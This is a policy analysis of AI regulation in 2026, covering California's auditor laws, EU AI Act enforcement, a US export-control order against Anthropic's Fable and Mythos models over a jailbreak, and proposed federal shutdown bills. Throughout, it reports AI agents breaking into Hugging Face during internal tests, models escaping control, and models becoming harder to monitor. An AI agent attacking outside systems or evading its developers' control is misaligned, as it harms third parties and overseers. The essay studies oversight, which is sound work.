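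AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with California law. Under the main conditions described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would compromise them. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. They must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limitations. An auditor who accepted restrictions like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood would have to disclose them.

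SB 813 adds an optional, higher rank for auditors. The state can designate an auditor that proves its expertise in AI risk as an "independent verification organization". If someone later sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

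That reward could work badly if audits are lenient. In the invented example, a developer held back a model because it faced a 50% chance of paying $40 billion in damages if the shortcut caused harm. If a favorable report from a lenient audit cut that chance to 20% without making the model any safer, the expected loss would fall from $0.6 billion to $0.36 billion, and the developer would release the model. A strict audit could instead reduce the chance of harm itself, which is what legislators want.

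Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. It could support the two state laws at little expense, since neither requires it to hire anyone.

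On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring the register forward to 2027. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on stricter measures. These included verifiers inside frontier companies to check their frameworks and risk assessments, a shutdown mechanism verified by the government, and incident reports that cover loss of control. Such reports would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The shutdown mechanism resembles one that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

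### The idea of a market in regulators

The idea of licensed private auditors for AI goes back at least to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Clark was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. He and Hadfield argued that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them fast enough, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

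Under this scheme, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and licenses private regulators that show they can meet it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways of supervising their clients. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails.

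Developers may pick the most lenient private regulator. Clark and Hadfield recognise this danger, and their answer depends on the government being able to measure results and punish failure. This is plausible for frequent accidents, such as errors in medical software, because a bad regulator's clients would soon have visibly worse records. It is much less plausible for catastrophes. If a regulator halved a risk from 2% a year to 1%, it could take decades to detect the change from accidents alone. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

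California has adopted only part of the idea.

| Feature | Clark and Hadfield | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private body | The government | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes | No |
| Who sets the goal? | The government | Existing state law, which mostly refers back to the company's framework |
| Main reason to hire one | It is compulsory | Possible help in a lawsuit, or reassurance for investors and customers |

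Companies have no duty to buy audits, so demand for strict ones has to come from customers, investors and courts, whose pressure has been weak elsewhere. Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has had a covered audit and how it dealt with the findings, which could create some demand. The White House accord will create more, because its signatories have promised to appoint external auditors by the end of 2026. But they will choose those auditors before California's register opens, and the reports will go to their own boards.

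### Does a binding text become a weaker one?

SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to be careful about every sentence in its framework. A precise promise, such as "we will not release a model that fails this test", is easier to enforce than a vague one, such as "we will take the results into account". If the law punishes only broken promises, a company can reduce its risk by promising less.

How strong this incentive is depends on the penalty. Suppose a demanding clause brings a company goodwill worth R, and let f be the chance that the company breaks the clause and pays a penalty of F. The company keeps the clause if

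R > f·F.

If f is 10% and F is $1 million, the clause needs to bring in only $100,000 of goodwill, a trivial amount for a company of this size. The small fine makes SB 53 weak, but it also gives companies little reason to dilute their frameworks. If legislators raised the maximum to 2% of revenue, it would be $940 million at Anthropic's May run rate, and the same clause would have to bring in $94 million of goodwill. Companies would follow their frameworks more carefully, but they would also be more cautious about what they put in them. The formula leaves out bad publicity and lawsuits by others, which could already make F much larger than the fine.

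Other parts of the law discourage companies from weakening their policies. A policy must cover all ten subjects, and the company must publicly justify any material change, which its staff and the press can check by comparing the old text with the new. But a company can still weaken its policy if it is willing to accept some criticism.

It is not yet clear whether SB 53 led companies to weaken their safety policies. OpenAI loosened its policy before the law bound it to anything, adding its clause about rivals five months before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic removed its pledge eight weeks after the law took effect, but competition explains that change at least as well. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Keeping two documents lets a company promise the public more than it promises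 the state. This may be good for safety if the alternative is a single document that promises less, but readers who don't know which document is binding can easily be misled.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is better evidence that the incentive is real. OpenAI read the disputed sentence narrowly when a broader reading would have meant admitting a violation, though it hadn't weakened the sentence before the release. But it might have defended itself the same way if it had only been accused of breaking its word. A proper test would score successive versions of every company's framework by a single rubric, much as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments, and look for an abrupt change in January 2026.

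Legislators could avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard for every framework. Under Schuett and colleagues' approach, regulators would begin with broad principles and make them more specific as they learn, so the minimum could rise over time. New York's requirement for more detail is a small step in that direction. California could also require companies to give notice before weakening a safeguard, so that a change couldn't take effect on the day of a release. SB 53 already requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers.

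## The European Union's rules and delayed releases

The European Union has the kind of minimum standard that California lacks. Under its AI Act, the developer of a very capable model must test the model and reduce its risks even if the company's own policy promises neither. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

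### Duties for the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the law presumes this risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is building such a model.

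The EU AI Act's *Article 55* then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date standard methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks.

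CSIS notes that the European rules cover disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, whereas the American state laws cover only catastrophes. Models released under an open licence aren't exempt, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but models released before August 2025 have longer to comply. The EU has postponed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this doesn't directly affect enforcement against model developers.

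These rules do not require prior approval, so a developer that has done its tests can release the model without waiting for an official to agree with the results.

### The code of practice

Article 55 leaves a lot open, such as how much testing is enough. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to supply the detail, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but under the EU AI Act it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are good enough. The main benefit of signing is therefore knowing in advance what officials will look for.

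Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta refused to sign any of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

The difference between the Act and the code could matter for outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. CSIS says the text of the Act doesn't require this. Virkkunen may have been thinking of the code's safety chapter, and if so, Meta could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

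### Tests inside the company

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that this exclusion puts laboratory testing outside the Commission's authority.

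There is a reasonable case that the Act covers some risks that arise before a model's release. Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act covered nothing before release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It may also matter whether an escaped model was already available in Europe, since the exclusion covers only models that are not yet on the market.

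A company that uses an unreleased model for ordinary work has a weaker claim to an exemption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but the exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It is less clear how far this applies to work done in a company's American offices. If the lawyers are right about testing, the Act leaves much the same gap before release as market discipline does.

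### Powers since August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on cooperation. Its AI Office, which supervises model developers, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In June, after Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, Virkkunen pointed out that requests for information and access would become mandatory only in August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

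The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce its risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these powers as a fallback for when the dialogues aren't enough. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

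The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators ask for a model's source code, its weights and the servers that host it, and for as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. If the limits OpenAI set for METR and Redwood seriously hindered the Commission's evaluation, OpenAI couldn't impose them.

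In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. This comes close to requiring prior approval, but the company can release the model unless officials act.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth, whereas California's is only minutes of Anthropic's revenue. At Anthropic's May run rate, 3% would be $1.4 billion. The developer in the invented example holds its model back if its expected loss rises by more than $0.3 billion, so the fine would deter it if it saw a little over a 21% chance of paying the full amount for taking the shortcut. If officials acted only after serious harm, which the shortcut makes more likely by only 2 percentage points, the expected fine would rise by no more than $28 million and the company would release the model. The fine can deter a developer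 of this size only if the Commission is likely to discover poor testing before anything goes wrong.

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

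### Enforcement so far

The Commission has used only the mildest of its powers.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| October | The Commission requests information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks |
| 9 October | The Commission's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions |
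| December or January | The Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg |

The first date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August instead, but MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

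Mondaq describes two sets of requests that the Commission made in August. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published full summaries of their training material nor joined the informal dialogues. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers.

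Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The November questions were more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

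In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the European Commission's action an investigation. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. There is no public record of a compulsory model evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the EU's AI rules.

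Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. California's officials, by contrast, decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, partly because companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

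In an open letter, Pour Demain, other groups and Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those claims independently, such as those about evaluation results. The AI Office does have one other source of information, a new channel for whistleblowers.

The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls at the start of February 2027.

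### How often European users had to wait

A common objection to European regulation is that it makes Europeans wait for models that Americans already have. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and UK with those in the US.

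| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The ranking in the last row is from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures how capable models are. Even Claude 3 Opus was late only for people who used Anthropic's website, since European developers could build products with it as soon as American developers could. Delays generally became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies delayed or withheld no public release in either market, although they offered some models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations.

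GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases. This total apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both markets, because 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The researchers used public sources to tentatively attribute 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The other three cases are in neither group.

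The report received extensive feedback but no formal peer review, and its attributions of cause are its weakest part. Companies rarely publish their legal advice, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulators for a delay, even when the real cause is an unfinished product. GovAI could also have missed delays caused by regulation if companies kept their legal worries private. Still, if GovAI wrongly blamed regulation in a third of the 56 cases, regulation would remain the main cause in more than half of all 68.

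### What the delays cost and who caused them

Most of the regulatory delay came from data-protection law, especially doubts about training models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed releases, so GovAI's figures are weak evidence against safety rules.

The findings are equally weak evidence that safety rules cause no delay. The AI Act's duties applied for only ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not enforce them at any point during it. A company that expected no penalty had little reason to hold a model back from Europe. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

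The UK and the EU have broadly similar data-protection laws, but companies delayed or withheld more models in the EU. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If so, the Commission could avoid some delay under the AI Act, without lowering the standard, by explaining early what it expects. The code of practice may already do part of this.

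The data-protection cases also show that legal limits can change release decisions at very large companies, which the loss of customers has rarely done. But keeping a model out of Europe doesn't in itself make it safer. GovAI's study measured how often people waited, but not what they lost by waiting or whether the delay prevented any harm. It counts a delay to fix a real privacy problem the same as one caused by an overly cautious lawyer, so it can't provide the error rates needed to judge a regulator.

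John Lidiard, one of the researchers, wants policymakers to consider delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. Developers' own decisions can also delay access. Anthropic held Mythos back from ordinary customers for about four months, longer than Europeans waited for the Claude 3 Opus web app. GovAI suggests that American national-security restrictions, such as the June order that also cut off European users, may now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

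### Effects on developers' safety work

There is little evidence that the AI Act made any developer more careful. The Commission says that it held the compliance dialogues to improve how developers assess and reduce risks, and that most of the relevant companies are implementing the code. It doesn't name any test that a company added or release that it changed as a result.

Among individual companies, xAI is the best candidate for one that the Act may have influenced, because it published its late report on Grok 4 in the month the Act's duties began. But public criticism from rivals' researchers explains the timing at least as well. xAI also signed the code's safety chapter but still offered the tool behind the Grok images a few months later.

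OpenAI announced its first training pause on 18 August 2026, shortly after the Commission gained its powers. The AI Office didn't send any formal requests until six days later, so they can't have caused the pause. The break-in at Hugging Face gave OpenAI a much more obvious reason for it. The Act's duty to reduce risks had by then applied for almost a year and hadn't prevented the break-in.

Disclosure went badly in the first year. More than 30 companies still hadn't published adequate summaries of their training material when the AI Office wrote to them, although some may have had older models with more time to comply. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative, but that approach evidently didn't persuade everyone to follow even a fairly simple rule.

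The Act could affect safety outside Europe, because what a developer learns from an extra test before selling a model in the EU can also protect Americans. American companies' safety frameworks resemble what the code requires, but the Act may not be the reason, since the largest developers began publishing them in 2023, before the EU had adopted it. CSIS describes governments and companies as having developed these practices together, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. American state laws include the same core measures, so a developer might now keep its framework to comply with California's law even if the EU repealed the Act.

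OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the November questions could provide more direct evidence, because the Commission asked both companies what they had changed. The Commission hasn't published the answers, and even if they describe real improvements, officials would still have to work out whether the companies made them because of the law or because their agents had broken into other people's computers.

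## The order against Claude Fable 5 and the bills to block releases

The US government took a frontier model off the market seven weeks before the European Commission gained the power to do so. The US had no law written for the purpose, so it used export controls, which normally keep weapons, chips and sensitive technology away from foreign rivals.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic sold two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was generally available and had safeguards that limited its use for finding software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to far fewer customers.

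At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

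Under export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans.

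The letter cited national security but contained no details. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They feared hostile users could reach the cyber abilities that Fable was supposed to withhold.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

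Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one such jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, that standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers."

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor. The government could reasonably have worried that a method that found trivial flaws in one program would find serious ones in another. That worry would apply equally to any rival model with the same ability, but the directive covered only Anthropic's.

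### What customers lost

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Businesses that had built it into their products or internal tools lost access without notice. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every place their software called the model, including indirect calls through other suppliers. Claude Opus 4.8 still worked, but some companies would have had to test it before switching.

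At its May run rate, Anthropic would have earned about $2.3 billion from all its products in the 18 days before the government relaxed the controls. The lost sales were probably much smaller, since its other models remained available. The $2.3 billion excludes any losses to customers from the interruption.

Before the order, Anthropic was under market pressure to loosen Fable's safeguards, which the government thought were too weak. Many customers complained that the safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic said it had hurt its standing with customers by keeping their data for 30 days, which helped it investigate jailbreaks.

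### How the shutdown ended

In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic announced the relaxed controls on 30 June and that Fable was available worldwide again by 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

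Anthropic made several promises:

- It would give federal authorities its frontier models before release, so that they could look for weaknesses.
- It would assign research teams to make sure that its models didn't conflict with government priorities.
- It would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

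These terms mostly concern future models, and Fable and Mythos went back to the same groups of users as before. The severity scale could be the most useful result, because the dispute was largely about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

### Speed, error, secrecy and appeal

The order worked within hours, whereas Ofcom's investigation of Grok was still open after nine months. The order could work that fast because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

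The order was also poorly targeted. An American criminal with a jailbreak is as dangerous as a foreign one, and a British hospital trying to fix its own software is no threat. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He called it "simply cartoonish" and pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories.

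Nobody outside the negotiations can say whether the government was right about the risk. Officials may have overestimated it, or they may have obtained a fix that neither side described. The order is therefore poor evidence of how often a regulator would wrongly block a model, and the case against prior approval depends on that error rate.

Some secrecy was sensible, because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers. But other developers couldn't tell from the directive what standard their own models had to meet. Outsiders also couldn't rule out a bad motive. The directive came less than three months after Judge Lin found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and Politico reported that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A written finding with technical reasons would have made it easier to tell whether the directive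 was a security measure or a continuation of that dispute.

The order may also discourage developers from being honest about the dangers of their models, if their warnings can become grounds for shutting down their products. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves" by describing Mythos as too dangerous for wide release.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the government that had restricted them. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still bring constitutional claims. Market pressure also strengthened the government's position, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as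 Bove notes, investors would worry about a government able to turn off the company's models at will.

### A voluntary review backed by other powers

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

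The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance. That disclaimer applies only to that section, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls. Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, partly because it had a longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

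The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. Because the test measures cyber ability, it could also miss a model whose main danger is help with biological weapons. Collecting sensitive information about several companies' models also creates an attractive target for attackers.

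The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might turn these reviews into "soft mandates". There are signs that it has: Anthropic promised early access as part of getting Fable back, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A company can legally refuse a request, but it now knows the government has other ways to stop a release. Such requests may produce the caution that supporters of legal limits want, but the government doesn't have to publish its reasons for them, and a company that gives in has no decision to appeal.

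### Five proposals for a statute

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process. Five current proposals would give the government some version of that power.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. Besides providing for emergency orders, it would require safety frameworks that meet federal minimum standards, annual compliance audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The largest developers would also need a licensed independent verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

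Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, the same day. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Its sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

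Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private text. The framework behind it applies only to developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In mid-September, Stan (2026) wrote in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that nobody had published the bill's text and that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

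Representative Pramila Jayapal released her National AI Charter Act as a framework on 1 October but has not yet introduced it as a bill. It would treat AI companies somewhat like national banks, which need a charter to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It is the only one of the five that would require every high-risk system to be approved before release.

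| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | National AI Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, with its exact powers unsettled | Federal officials approve systems; Congress charters companies worth $1bn or more |
| Threshold | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or of over $1bn in damage | An incident with 10 deaths or $100m in damage, or a model that escapes control, resists shutdown or hides its actions | Near-term risk at the same level of harm as in the FRONTIER Act | A model judged unsafe | A high-risk system not shown to be safe |
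| Before or after release | Both | After an incident | Both | Before | Before, with shutdown possible later |
| Courts | Review after the order | Review after the order | Approval before the order | Company may challenge a block | Not described |
| Penalties | Up to $10m per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | Up to $20m a day for defying an order | Not public | Not public | Civil penalties; perjury for false safety certifications |
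| State law | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No general preemption | Overrides some state rules on the same subjects | Overrides state AI laws | States may be stricter |

### How the bills would handle another Fable

If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would have allowed the June shutdown, because a few minor vulnerabilities don't put 50 lives or $1 billion at imminent risk. The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have allowed it either. It applies only after an incident, and its definition of an incident concerns what a model does on its own or against its developer's wishes, so a user getting around the safeguards doesn't clearly fit. Under Jayapal's framework, officials would have decided before the launch whether to allow the release, and they might well have approved it, since the government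 had already helped test Fable's safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act would also correct much of what was wrong with the June procedure. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how an order would work:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
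2. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives a copy. A mistaken provisional order could still last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the restrictions on Fable. That is a long time for a developer with a lead of only a few months over its rivals.

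The Kill Switch Act gives a company less protection. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while it waits. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can then go to a federal appeals court.

Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before an order took effect, which should prevent more mistaken orders than a later appeal would. But the government would have to assemble convincing evidence before it could restrict a model, and much of that evidence might be on the developer's computers. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act is a little looser. It would be the only route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still be able to use export controls if they gave a different national-security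 reason.

Both texts set a very high threshold for intervention. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading laboratories caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials wouldn't have to wait for such harm, but they would have to show that it was close, and they would have little evidence for a catastrophe without precedent.

Below that bar, the FRONTIER Act relies on the licensed verifiers. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The release inequality similarly compares society's expected loss, p·H, with the gain, g, but it counts only the risk and gain that a shortcut adds. The verifiers would weigh the whole model's risk against its whole benefit. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and carries $10 billion of expected harm, and that a delay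 costing $1 billion would halve the harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the delay, although waiting would leave society $4 billion better off. Federal officials could reduce this problem by writing strict minimum standards.

The daily fines are much larger than California's but still small for the richest developers. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a daily fine of $10 million would be roughly 5% of that, and $20 million about 11%. A company might pay that for a while to keep an important model running. The threat of criminal charges under the FRONTIER Act would probably matter more. The bill also treats each day a safety report is late as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. If it had covered Google's three-week delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, the maximum fine would have been about $21 million.

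### Would the bills cover a model still in testing?

The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test, so it shows whether each proposal reaches a model before release.

The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders restricting a model's development and internal use, and its verifiers would examine internal use. Developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been reportable, because the bill counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, however little harm it causes. The bill's exception for tests applies only to a model that deceives its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post by a writer who is not a lawyer, reads the bill the same way but notes that the government could still act only on large events. The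 damage to Hugging Face was too small for the secretary to have issued an emergency order. Such an order couldn't have stopped the attack, because OpenAI didn't identify its agents until a week after the attack had ended.

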